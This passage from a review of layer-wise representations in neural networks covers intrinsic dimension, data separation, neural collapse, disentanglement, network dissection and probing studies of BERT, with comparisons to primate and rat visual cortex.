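Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the dimension usually rose and then fell. In VGG networks and residual networks, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. By the last hidden layer it had fallen to between about 12 and 25, and networks with lower values there tended to make fewer errors on new images (r = 0.94). In an untrained network, the dimension stayed almost constant across layers. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension rose in the second half of the network.

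A network can untangle classes without flattening their manifolds. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the manifolds had an intrinsic dimension of about 18, but a flat subspace needed about 200 dimensions to capture 90% of the variation, which shows that they were still curved.

Ansuini and colleagues suggested that the dimension rises at first because early layers remove large but irrelevant variations, such as overall brightness, that dominate the input. They tested this by adding a random amount of brightness to each picture of a digit, which lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these pictures showed the rise and fall, while one trained on the originals showed no initial rise. Work on rat visual cortex also suggests that later areas discard brightness.

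The same experiment illustrates a warning in Cagnetta and colleagues' paper on the Random Hierarchy Model that approaches based on intrinsic dimension can give counterintuitive results. Adding an independent source of variation, such as brightness, cannot reduce the number of coordinates needed to describe the pictures. Yet the estimate fell, because the brightness differences were so large that the data looked almost one-dimensional at the scale of the distances between neighbours. A rising estimate may therefore mean only that a layer has shrunk one dominant direction. A low dimension also isn't always desirable. According to Li and colleagues, manifolds with few dimensions allow higher capacity but make it harder to learn a new category from a few examples.

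### A high-dimensional phase in language models

Language models show a similar peak in intrinsic dimension. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) gave 20-token extracts of text to five models with 32 layers each and measured the activations at the last token. In four models, the intrinsic dimension was high from about layer 7 to layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When they shuffled the order of the tokens, the dimension stayed low throughout, so the peak seems to depend on the structure of language and not just on which words occur.

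The peak also coincided with a change in what the layers represent. Extracts that were close together at the peak were often far apart at the input. The activations did poorly in tests of grammar and meaning before the peak and fairly well from the peak onwards. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) adds that layers before the peak have little similarity to those after it, and interprets this as a shift from building abstract features to predicting the next token. The shift was sharp in most of the models it examined but more gradual in Pythia.

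This is better evidence for stages than the dimension curve alone, because several independent measurements change at about the same depth. But a peak in dimension does not always mark the most meaningful layers. In a thesis written in 2022, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) examined a transformer trained to generate images and found that images of the same class were close neighbours in its middle layers, where the intrinsic dimension was lowest.

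### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a much simpler pattern in networks trained to classify images. They measured how poorly the classes separate at each layer with a quantity they call separation fuzziness:

F = Tr(S_w · S_b⁺)

S_w is a matrix describing the spread of images around their class means, S_b describes the spread of the class means themselves, and S_b⁺ is its pseudoinverse (a substitute for the inverse, which does not exist here). Tr adds up the diagonal entries. F is therefore large when the images of each class spread widely compared with the distances between classes. After l layers, He and Su found

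F(l) ≈ ρ^l · F(0)

with ρ between 0 and 1, so every layer reduces the fuzziness by about the same factor. In one 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818. The fuzziness therefore halved about every three and a half layers.

He and Su suggest that equal steps might be useful because, for a given total reduction in fuzziness, they are the least sensitive to disturbances in the weights. Suppose two layers together reduce fuzziness to 0.04 of its original value, and a disturbance adds 0.01 to each layer's factor. If both factors were 0.2, the product would rise to 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0441. If they were 0.4 and 0.1, it would rise to 0.41 × 0.11 = 0.0451. The argument assumes that the disturbance is the same at every layer, which He and Su consider improbable.

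The law describes only the training images and appears only late in training, because the lower layers at first progress faster than the upper ones. It did not appear in networks without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. In residual networks, it holds only from block to block. In a draft from March 2023, He and Su reported that it did not seem to hold for language models such as BERT. The theorem by Wang and colleagues predicts a similar constant rate for linear layers, but uses a different measure of separation.

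### Partial collapse in the middle of the network

If training continues after a network has classified every training image correctly, the last hidden layer often approaches a state known as neural collapse, in which all images of a class end up at almost the same point and the class means lie as far apart as possible, at equal angles. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) looked for this state in earlier layers of three networks, the largest an 18-layer residual network.

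They found partial collapse in most hidden layers, but its two aspects changed differently with depth. The spread within classes decreased steadily over the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening up to the last layer. This could suggest two overlapping stages, one that gathers each class together and a longer one that pushes the classes apart. On CIFAR-100, however, the spread within classes did not clearly decrease over training.

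In *Are all layers created equal*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) studied larger networks and harder datasets and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where compression happens. In both residual networks and image transformers, late layers compressed the classes fastest. In residual networks with 50 or more layers trained on CIFAR-10, compression increased through the early layers, stalled in the middle and resumed near the end. The extra middle layers added little accuracy. Networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 95.55%, 95.58% and 95.58%, compared with 94.72% for one with 18 layers.

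Zhou and colleagues did find He and Su's roughly constant rate in the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, so their slightly different measure probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The law seems to hold for small networks that need all their layers and to fail for networks with more layers than they need. The conflict with Parker and colleagues, who used smaller networks and a different training loss, is harder to explain.

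### Constant progress and distinct stages

A constant rate of separation, in which every layer makes the same relative progress, is compatible with distinct stages. As with Parley's transformers, layers with different jobs can make steady progress towards the final answer. In the two-level toy grammar, translating pairs of letters into p, q and r reduces the eight forms of each class to two, and applying the top-level rules reduces those two to one. Both steps compress the class, but they use different rules, and the second depends on the result of the first.

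The late jump in capacity is equally weak evidence for a separate final stage. Suppose each of five layers halves the spread within classes, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first layer accounts for about half of the total reduction, but on a logarithmic scale all five layers contribute equally. If we plot one divided by the spread, the last layer accounts for about half of the total increase. Capacity behaves more like this last measure, because its formula divides by D and R². The same gradual process could therefore produce an early drop in spread, a constant rate of separation and a late jump in capacity.

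The plateau that Zhou and colleagues found is different, because a constant rate would not produce a plateau on any of these scales. They interpret the middle layers as redundant. That may be correct, but a layer can compute something that later layers need without separating the classes further.

Doimo's thesis provides more direct evidence of separate steps because it examines which groups form, not just how far apart they are. In a 152-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, the images formed a single cluster at layer 34. By layer 97 they had split into animals and objects, and clusters for the final classes appeared only around layer 140. An image transformer also separated broad categories before narrow ones, but more gradually and starting in the middle of the network. Later layers may use the broad categories to find the class, or the broad categories may just be easier to separate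 and so appear earlier as the whole representation improves.

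## How vision networks separate the properties of an image

A photograph of a dog shows where the dog is, how large it appears, which way it faces and how the light falls on it. A network that only has to name the animal could discard this information or keep it in a form that does not interfere with naming. Either would make the classes easier to separate, so the measurements in the previous section do not distinguish between them. The difference affects how layers can divide up the work, because later layers can only use information that earlier layers have kept.

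### Four kinds of separation

Researchers often call a representation "disentangled" without saying which of several things they mean. A hypothetical layer with two units shows how the meanings differ. The layer receives a picture of a cup on the left, then the same cup on the right. To tell position apart from identity, we also need a second object, a ball. The table gives the activations of the two units under five codes.

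| Code | Cup, left | Cup, right | Ball, left | Ball, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant to position | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Tangled | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 1) |
| Linearly decodable | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Factorised | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 5) | (5, 3) |
| Aligned with units | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (4, 4) |

Moving the cup does not change the invariant code, so no later layer can recover its position. The tangled code contains the position, since the two units are equal when the object is on the left and unequal when it is on the right. But no weighted sum of the two activations separates left from right, so a linear probe would fail to detect it.

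The linearly decodable code solves that problem. Twice the second unit minus the first gives 1 for anything on the left and 4 for anything on the right. Twice the first minus the second gives 1 for a cup and 4 for a ball. But the two properties still interfere. Moving an object changes the activations by (1, 2), while replacing the cup with the ball changes them by (2, 1), and these directions are only 37 degrees apart. A decoder that ignores position can use only 60% of the difference between cup and ball, so noise causes errors more easily.

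In the factorised code, the two changes, (2, −2) and (2, 2), are perpendicular, so a decoder can use the whole difference. But neither unit has a simple meaning. The first has the value 3 both for a cup on the right and for a ball on the left. The aligned code is the only one in which one unit responds to position and the other to identity.

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, defined measures for two of these notions. For position, they are

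invariance = 1 − (variance caused by position) / (total variance)

factorisation = 1 − (position variance along the directions of other properties) / (variance caused by position)

To find the directions of the other properties, Lindsey and Issa average the activations over all positions and keep the directions that contain 90% of the remaining variance. The last three codes in the table all have an invariance of 0.5, because position and identity cause equal amounts of variance, but their factorisation scores are 0.36, 1 and 1. In a simulation with ten two-valued features, they varied the angle between the directions of two of the features. A linear classifier trained on a few noisy examples performed worse the closer the two directions were, although both features remained linearly separable.

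### What single units respond to

Alignment is the easiest of the four to examine because it concerns one unit at a time. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored the units of convolutional networks against 1,197 labelled concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of their images had a label for every pixel.

Bau and colleagues enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image and kept the regions where the activation was among the highest 0.5% for that unit. They then compared these regions with the pixels that show a concept, adding up over all the images:

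score = pixels in both / pixels in at least one

A unit with a score above 0.04 counts as a detector, and the concept with the highest score becomes its label. This threshold is low. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 9,000, and the two overlap in 400, the score is 400/9,600, or 0.042. The unit then counts as a dog detector even though it misses about 96% of the dog pixels and 60% of the pixels in its regions show something else. The researchers report that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

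People also described the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the units whose descriptions other raters accepted:

| Convolutional layer | Accepted units | Colour | Texture or material | Object part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
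| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 66 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 81 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 31 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Among the units whose automatic labels raters accepted, colour units fall from 63% in the first layer to 6% in the fifth, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. The change is gradual, with object units already the largest group in the third layer and texture and material units most numerous in the fourth. The labels are less reliable in early layers, where raters accepted 37% of them, compared with 71% in the last layer.

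Bau and colleagues then asked whether single units are special at all, or whether any direction in a layer would look just as meaningful. They rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet by replacing its 256 activations with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that all distances and angles stayed the same. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. The network's accuracy cannot change, because the next layer can undo the rotation and then proceed as before. If f(x) is the original layer, Q the rotation and g the rest of the network, then

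g(Qᵀ · Q · f(x)) = g(f(x))

So units are more meaningful than typical directions, but a network doesn't need meaningful units to be accurate. In the small example, a rotation of this kind turns the aligned code into a factorised one.

Training conditions can also reduce alignment without reducing accuracy. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, its accuracy on scenes rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but it had clearly fewer detectors. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but widening it further added few new concepts.

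The concepts that units detect also depend on the training task. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because it helps to recognise a bed and a lamp before deciding that a picture shows a bedroom. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. These findings fit the idea that units represent intermediate results needed for the task. But the scores only show that a detector is present, and a scene network could have a bed detector without using it to recognise bedrooms.

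### A car detector built from parts

The weights between units provide some evidence about how later layers use what earlier layers detect. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced small groups of connected units, or circuits, in the image network InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. In one circuit, which detects cars, three units in the same layer respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels respectively, and a unit in the next layer combines them. That unit's weights for windows are positive in the upper part of its filter and negative in the lower part, and its weights for wheels are the reverse, so it responds most strongly when windows appear above wheels.

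This is close to a pipeline, since the car unit takes the part units' outputs as input and the arrangement of the weights makes sense. It also shows why a classifier needs some information about position, at least for parts. In the next layer, however, the car signal spreads over several units that mainly respond to dogs. A later layer could still recover the signal from a combination of units, so it may still have its own direction in activation space, though one that no longer lines up with a single unit. Someone who looked only for single car units would conclude that the network had stopped representing cars at that depth.

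### From colours to objects in vision transformers

The order in which concepts appear across the layers of convolutional networks may simply follow from their design, because early units take input from only a small patch of the image. Image transformers don't have this limit and could in principle represent objects from the first layer.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the units of four image transformers, each with 12 layers and 768 output units per layer. They recorded which of about 113,000 images activated each unit most, then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a word fits an image, to choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. They kept only labels that scored above the layer's average, which left a little over 300 labelled units per layer.

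All four transformers detected colours in their earliest layers. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different concepts roughly doubled from fewer than 100 in the early layers, largely because many early units shared a label. In the first layer of one transformer, for example, 19 units had the label "green". A separate program that estimates how complex an image looks to people gave higher scores to the images that activated later units. In one model, DINOv2, however, complexity peaked in the middle layers, then fell before rising again at the end.

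The pattern was similar in ResNet50, a convolutional network, so a small field of view can't be the only cause. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts need several non-linear steps in any architecture. The training objective had a smaller effect. In CLIP's image transformer, trained on captioned pictures, about a quarter of the labelled units in late layers responded to activities such as golf or cooking. When the researchers trained the networks further on images of blood cells, the proportion of colour and texture units rose and the proportion of animal and object units fell.

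The method leaves out more than half of the units in each layer, including those that respond to several unrelated things. If early layers represented objects by combinations of units, the method would not detect those representations. The results therefore show the layer at which individual units begin to represent objects, which may be later than the layer at which objects can first be decoded from the layer's activity.

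### Position, size and pose

Hong (2015), in *Neural mechanisms underlying core visual perception of objects*, tested how well people judge an object's category, identity, position, size and viewing angle after a brief glimpse. Weighted sums of the responses of neurons in monkey IT, the last area of the ventral stream, predicted the pattern of human performance across these tasks. This suggests that IT retains information about where an object is and which way it faces, contrary to the traditional view that later areas of the ventral stream gradually lose these details because they don't affect what the object is.

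In 2016 Hong and colleagues reported how information about an object's properties changes from one visual area of the brain to the next. They used 5,760 pictures of 64 three-dimensional objects, placed at varying positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds. Linear decoders recovered every measured property more accurately from inferior temporal (IT) cortex than from earlier areas, including position, which many people had considered a low-level property. A network trained only to categorise photographs showed the same pattern, with its last hidden layer giving the most accurate results for every property.

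An object's position becomes easier to read in deeper layers, even though the pixels already specify where everything in the picture is. To locate the object, a decoder has to know which edges belong to it and which belong to the background, and that requires some of the same work as recognising it. The finding applies to objects in cluttered scenes, since a bright spot on an empty screen would have no background edges to rule out.

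An earlier study of AlexNet seems to conflict with this. Pepik, Benenson and colleagues (2015), in *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?*, sorted the activations of each layer into clusters and measured how mixed each cluster was by its entropy, which is 0 bits for a cluster of only cars and 1 bit for one that is half cars and half buses. Clusters became much purer by class from the first convolutional layer to the last hidden layer, but they stayed about equally mixed at every depth by azimuth and elevation (the horizontal and vertical angles of view) and by the shape of the particular object.

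Clustering and decoding measure different things. Clusters form along the directions in which activations vary most. If a network magnifies the differences between classes tenfold and leaves the differences between viewing angles unchanged, the clusters will follow class, but a linear decoder can still recover the angle from the directions with less variation. Constant entropy is therefore compatible with both invariance and a factorised code in which class has become dominant. Pepik and colleagues concluded that layers are to some extent invariant to these properties. But they also found that detectors based on such networks performed unevenly across viewing angles and sizes, so the invariance is far from complete.

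Lindsey and Issa's measures can separate these possibilities. They first analysed recordings from 128 sites in each of two monkey visual areas, V4 and IT, made while the monkeys viewed objects whose pose and background varied independently of their identity. Both factorisation and invariance increased from V4 to IT. To see how much factorisation contributes to recognition, they rotated the average response to each object so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object vary most. The rotation didn't change the amount of variation within or between objects, but it made a linear decoder much worse at identifying which of the 64 objects a monkey had seen. Because the rotation makes the two kinds of variation overlap almost as much as possible, the result shows that good decoding requires factorisation, but not how much the brain gains from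 the increase in factorisation between V4 and IT.

They then measured factorisation and invariance in many image networks, using 100 scenes in which they varied the background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint one at a time. In the final layers, trained networks had higher factorisation than an untrained one for all four properties. Their invariance was usually higher for background and lighting but lower for pose and viewpoint. So training makes the activations depend more on pose and viewpoint, while separating that variation from the directions in which other properties vary. This compares trained networks with an untrained one, so it doesn't show at which layer the change happens.

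*Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* (2021) reports that object representations in 14 convolutional networks become less tolerant of changes such as a new viewpoint from lower to higher layers. In the human brain, they become more tolerant from lower to higher areas. The paper suggests that the networks may recognise objects by grouping all their appearances under one label, without preserving the relationships between objects when the view changes. In the factorised code above, the difference between cup and ball is the same on the left as on the right, so a decoder trained on the left would also work on the right. Lindsey and Issa's measure of factorisation does not require that difference to stay the same, so a network could score highly and still need to learn each viewpoint separately.

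### Contrast, edges and corners in rats and in VGG-16

Later layers might also discard simple properties such as brightness and contrast once the network no longer needs them. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, looked for this in VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and compared the network with the visual cortex of rats. They chose rats because experimenters can record from a whole series of visual areas using the same pictures, which is difficult in monkeys.

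The rat data came from an earlier experiment in which anaesthetised animals saw ten objects in 38 views each, or 380 conditions in all. The views differed in position, size, rotation and other respects. The recordings covered 228 units in V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and units in three successive areas: 131 in LM, 260 in LI and 152 in LL. The earlier work had shown that single neurons in later areas provide less information about brightness and contrast, and more about which object is present regardless of view.

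For the network, Muratore and colleagues selected 250 units per layer and recorded their responses to 1,500 photographs. For each unit, they also measured several properties of the patch of the photograph that the unit receives: its average brightness, its contrast, the orientation of its strongest edge, and the orientations of its two strongest edges, which roughly describe a corner. They then calculated how much the unit's activation reveals about each property:

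information = I(X; Y) / H(X)

Here X is the property, Y is the activation, I(X; Y) is the mutual information between them and H(X) is the entropy of the property. The result is 0 if the activation gives no information about the property and 1 if it determines the property exactly. For example, if half of the patches were dark and half bright, a unit whose activation correctly indicated which kind a patch was nine times out of ten would score 0.53.

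The properties followed different courses through the trained network:

- Information about brightness fell throughout, with the largest loss caused by training in the first layer.
- Information about contrast rose to a peak in the third convolutional layer and then fell sharply.
- Information about edge orientation peaked in the fifth convolutional layer and then also fell sharply.
- Information about corners peaked in the fifth layer too, but declined more slowly and levelled off in the middle layers.
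- Information about the category stayed low for about half of the network, rose in the last convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected ones.

Trained networks lose brightness early because their filters tend to have positive and negative weights that cancel out. A filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 outputs 6 for both the pixels 2, 5 and 8 and the brighter pixels 12, 15 and 18, so it responds to the change across the patch and not to its overall brightness. A small random filter often has weights that are mostly of one sign, so its output changes with brightness.

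The later losses could be an effect of patch size, because units in deeper layers receive larger patches, and the contrast of a large patch is a different property from the contrast of a small one. However, an untrained network with the same patch sizes did not show these peaks. Muratore and colleagues also built hybrid networks with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. Contrast information kept rising through the random convolutional layers but fell in the fully trained network, so the trained later layers are responsible for the loss.

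The results in rats mostly agree. The fraction of neurons that respond to a single orientation falls from V1 to later areas in both rats and monkeys, while the fraction that responds to pairs of orientations rises. The rat data don't show the initial rise in contrast and orientation information, probably because the recordings began at V1 and left out the retina and thalamus.

Muratore and colleagues also measured the intrinsic dimension of the rats' responses, using the same estimator that Ansuini and colleagues had applied to networks. It was lowest in V1, highest in LI and intermediate in LM and LL, however many neurons they included. This resembles the rise and fall in image networks and supports their suggestion that removing brightness differences causes the rise. The support is not strong, because there are only four areas and the fall is a single small drop between the last two. The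 researchers point out that LL is not the end of the rat's visual pathway, so a larger drop might follow.

The order of the peaks in VGG-16 suggests a pipeline in which contrast helps the network find edges, edges help it find more complex shapes, and each property disappears once later layers no longer use it. Muratore and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. But they did not remove the contrast information to see whether edge detection fails, so their evidence shows which properties are present and in what order they appear, but not whether the network uses them. They also measured information in single units, not in whole layers, and a property can disappear from every unit but still be readable from a weighted sum of many. This may be why simple properties appear to fade in their study, while the position of objects became easier to decode in Hong's.

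### Single neurons in a face area

The rotation test on AlexNet has a close parallel in brain research. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) asked whether single neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT) represent single meaningful properties of a face. Classification networks are poor models for this because they tend to spread each property over many units. Another kind of network, the β-VAE, learns properties such as age, hairstyle or smiling without labels. It compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, called latent units, and then reconstructs the picture from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but also penalises latent units that depend on each other, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

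Higgins and colleagues used data from 159 neurons in one face-selective area of two macaques, which had viewed 2,100 faces. They trained β-VAEs on the same faces and predicted each neuron's activity from the latent units. Their alignment score is high when one latent unit accounts for most of the prediction and low when many contribute equally. The researchers also compared small samples of the neurons with the full set, and the β-VAEs scored as highly as these samples. The β-VAEs scored higher than all the alternatives, including a standard image classifier, ordinary autoencoders and a hand-built model of faces.

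When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, alignment dropped sharply, much as the number of detectors dropped when Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet. Across 400 β-VAEs, those with better-separated latent units matched the neurons more closely (r = 0.96). The best of them could reconstruct recognisable versions of unfamiliar faces from the activity of 12 neurons, while the nearest alternatives needed 27 and 30.

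These neurons seem to have preferred axes that correspond loosely to properties a person might name. When 300 people chose labels for the latent units, an average of 32% agreed on the same label for a unit, compared with 12% by chance. The latent units captured only some of the ways faces differ, and a larger version of the hand-built model explained more of the neurons' activity overall. All the faces were grey, centred, evenly lit and seen from the front, so the experiment could not show how the area separates a face from its position or angle.

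Studies of people give some support. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found that most dimensions learned by a similar model were interpretable and that they predicted brain activity measured with fMRI. Because fMRI averages over many neurons, it cannot test whether the dimensions align with single neurons. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) reports electrical recordings from the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain. About four in ten visually responsive channels there changed their activity steadily along some axis in the feature space of an image network. One such axis ran from natural to artificial objects. Each axis is a weighted combination of the network's features, so the brain's channels need not match the network's individual units.

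### Why properties separate without being asked to

Classification training rewards only correct labels, so it is not obvious why it should produce factorised representations. Chance accounts for some of the factorisation. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/n, so in a layer with 1,000 units they are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. If the other properties occupy 50 of the 1,000 dimensions, a property with a random direction would have a factorisation score of about 0.95. Lindsey and Issa allowed for this by comparing trained networks with an untrained one, and brain recordings with versions in which they had shuffled the object labels. Factorisation was higher in the trained networks and the original recordings, so chance does not fully explain it.

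Another reason is that the classifier's last layer takes weighted sums, which ignore any variation perpendicular to their weights. The network can therefore classify a dog correctly at every angle without erasing the effects of angle, as long as it keeps them out of the few directions that the last layer uses. This fits the finding that training increases factorisation of pose while reducing invariance to it. But it explains only why identity separates from everything else. Training on the labels doesn't reward the classifier for keeping pose apart from lighting, for example. Lindsey and Issa compared each property with a mixture of all the others, so their scores don't show whether pose and lighting separate from each other.

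Training on many tasks could produce that further separation. Suppose one task is to detect cups, another to detect objects on the left, and a third to detect cups on the left. The invariant code in the table supports only the first task. The factorised code supports all three. The sum of its two units identifies the cup, their difference gives the position, and a value below 2 in the first unit identifies a cup on the left. The more ways tasks combine the same properties, the more a network gains from representing each property once, in a form that every task can use. Lindsey and Issa note that earlier studies observed a related feature, abstraction, emerging in trained networks. A representation is abstract in this sense if a decoder for one property works whatever the values of the others.

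A network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories in effect performs 1,000 such tasks, and some of them probably depend on different combinations of shape, texture and colour. None of them requires the network to report where the object is, yet position became more readable in the network that Hong and colleagues studied. Position may help the network identify objects, as in the car circuit, where the windows have to be above the wheels. Information about position could also be a by-product of separating the object from its background.

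Other explanations start from the images rather than the tasks. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) found that different networks share many dimensions, and that the shared dimensions best match the brain. The paper suggests that they might be an efficient way to encode natural images, as edge filters are in the first layer, or that they might reflect the factors that generate images, such as objects, materials and lighting. Either could explain why networks trained on different tasks end up with similar properties.

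The result probably depends on more than the training images. Higgins and colleagues trained all their β-VAEs on the same faces, but how well the latent units separated the faces' properties still varied with β and the random starting weights. Ordinary autoencoders trained on the same faces without the extra penalty matched single neurons less well.

A rotated layer can hold the same factorised information, so factorisation alone does not explain why properties align with individual units. A plausible explanation is that the non-linear step in each layer acts on one unit at a time. Setting negative values to zero treats the axes of the units differently from all other directions, so training may favour placing useful properties along them. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation weakens this preference by making it easier for the axes to rotate during training, which would explain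 why they found fewer detectors in networks that use it.

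## What can be read from each layer with probes

Much of the evidence that networks work as pipelines comes from linear probes. Alain and Bengio trained one for every layer they examined, using the same classes that the network itself had to recognise. If h_k is the list of activations in layer k, the probe computes

prediction = softmax(W · h_k + b)

where the softmax turns a score for each class into a probability. Fitting W and b is a problem with no poor local solutions to get stuck in, so a high error should reflect the layer and not an unlucky run.

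A layer of an image network can contain hundreds of thousands of activations, and a probe that read them all might simply memorise its training images. In Inception v3, a convolutional network, Alain and Bengio therefore gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. In ResNet-50, a residual network, they reduced each filter's map to a single number. A ResNet-50 probe on the pixels got 99% of new ImageNet photographs wrong. The error then fell as follows:

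| Blocks | Numbers the probe reads | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The probes on Inception v3 improved just as steadily with depth. Training optimizes class separation only at the last layer, so the improvement across earlier layers is a by-product.

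Alain and Bengio asked whether the blocks of a residual network refine one representation or replace it with new ones. The probe errors fit refinement better, since they fall a little at almost every block and barely change at two of the three points where the size of the representation changes. At the other point, block 14, the error drops from 51% to 41%, but some of that drop may occur because the probe has twice as many inputs there. Even if the blocks refine one representation, the layers could still have different jobs, as in Parley's transformers.

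Probes give clearer evidence when part of a network does nothing. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for recognising digits and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers, even though their weights were not zero.

To find a pipeline in the layers, researchers have to probe for intermediate results instead of the final answer. It is not obvious what these results would be for a photograph, but linguists have long labelled them in sentences.

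### The classical pipeline in BERT

Older language software processed text in fixed steps. It first labelled the parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and only later worked out who did what to whom. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same steps in BERT, a transformer trained mainly to fill in missing words. They probed for eight kinds of label. Seven of them can be illustrated with the sentence "Anna fed the dog because it was hungry":

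- Parts of speech: "fed" is a verb.
- Constituents: "the dog" is a noun phrase.
- Dependencies: "dog" is the object of "fed".
- Entities: "Anna" is a person.
- Semantic roles: Anna does the feeding.
- Semantic proto-roles: Anna acts on purpose.
- Coreference: "it" is the dog.

The eighth task is to classify the relation between two phrases, such as cause and effect. In every task the probe receives only the activations at the words in question. When the task is to decide whether "it" refers to the dog, for example, the probe does not receive the activations at "hungry", so any information about the context has to come from BERT.

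Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe reads a weighted sum of all the layers:

h = γ · Σ s(l) · h(l)

Here γ is an overall scale, and the mixing weights s(l) are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns them along with its other weights, and their average position is the centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = Σ l · s(l)

The second method trains a series of probes. The first reads only layer 0, which represents each word without its context, and each later probe may also use one more layer. If Δ(l) is the improvement in score when layer l becomes available, then

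expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

with both sums starting at layer 1.

Suppose a probe on a four-layer model scores 60 with layer 0 alone, and 80, 88, 90 and 90 as layers 1 to 4 are added. The improvements are 20, 8, 2 and 0, so the expected layer is (20 + 16 + 6 + 0)/30 = 1.4. If the mixing weights for layers 0 to 4 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the centre of gravity is 2.5. The two numbers differ for the same task and model because the first depends on the layers at which most examples become solvable, and the second on which layers the probe weights most heavily when it can use them all.

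In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the order expected from the older software: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Entities fitted this order less well because the probe could label many of them after one layer but others only much later. Grammar tasks tended to depend on a few layers, while the mixing weights for relations and proto-roles were spread almost evenly over the network. The 12-layer version had the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth.

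Scores improved most in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that scores improve early because shallow statistics are enough to guess many of the labels.

Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto, the probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a city. Once the probe for semantic roles identified Toronto as the one getting smoked, the entity label changed to organisation, meaning the team. In a strict pipeline, a later step could not correct an earlier one. The timing suggests that BERT used the semantic role to revise the entity label, but other information in the sentence could have caused both changes.

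### How the choice of examples changes the order

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim found the same rough order in a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one, each with 12 layers (*What's so special about BERT's layers?*, 2020). Within a single task, however, the results were much less orderly. For parts of speech, they trained a separate probe on each layer of both models, including layer 0. All 26 probes were right on the same 85% of the test words, so they concentrated on the remaining 1,720.

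Probe accuracy changed differently across these layers for different parts of speech. Function words became easier to recognise over about six layers and then stayed that way. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer than on nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognise in the later layers. The probes labelled some words correctly in early and late layers but not in between. In one sentence, the multilingual model's probes mistook the Dutch conjunction *maar* ("but") for an adverb in layers 3 to 7 only. A peak in average accuracy therefore doesn't identify a layer where the model does its part-of-speech tagging.

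A more serious problem is that the order depends on which examples the researchers use. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) examined the effect of context length, the number of tokens a prediction has to span. Longer spans often need more layers, and some tasks have longer spans than others.

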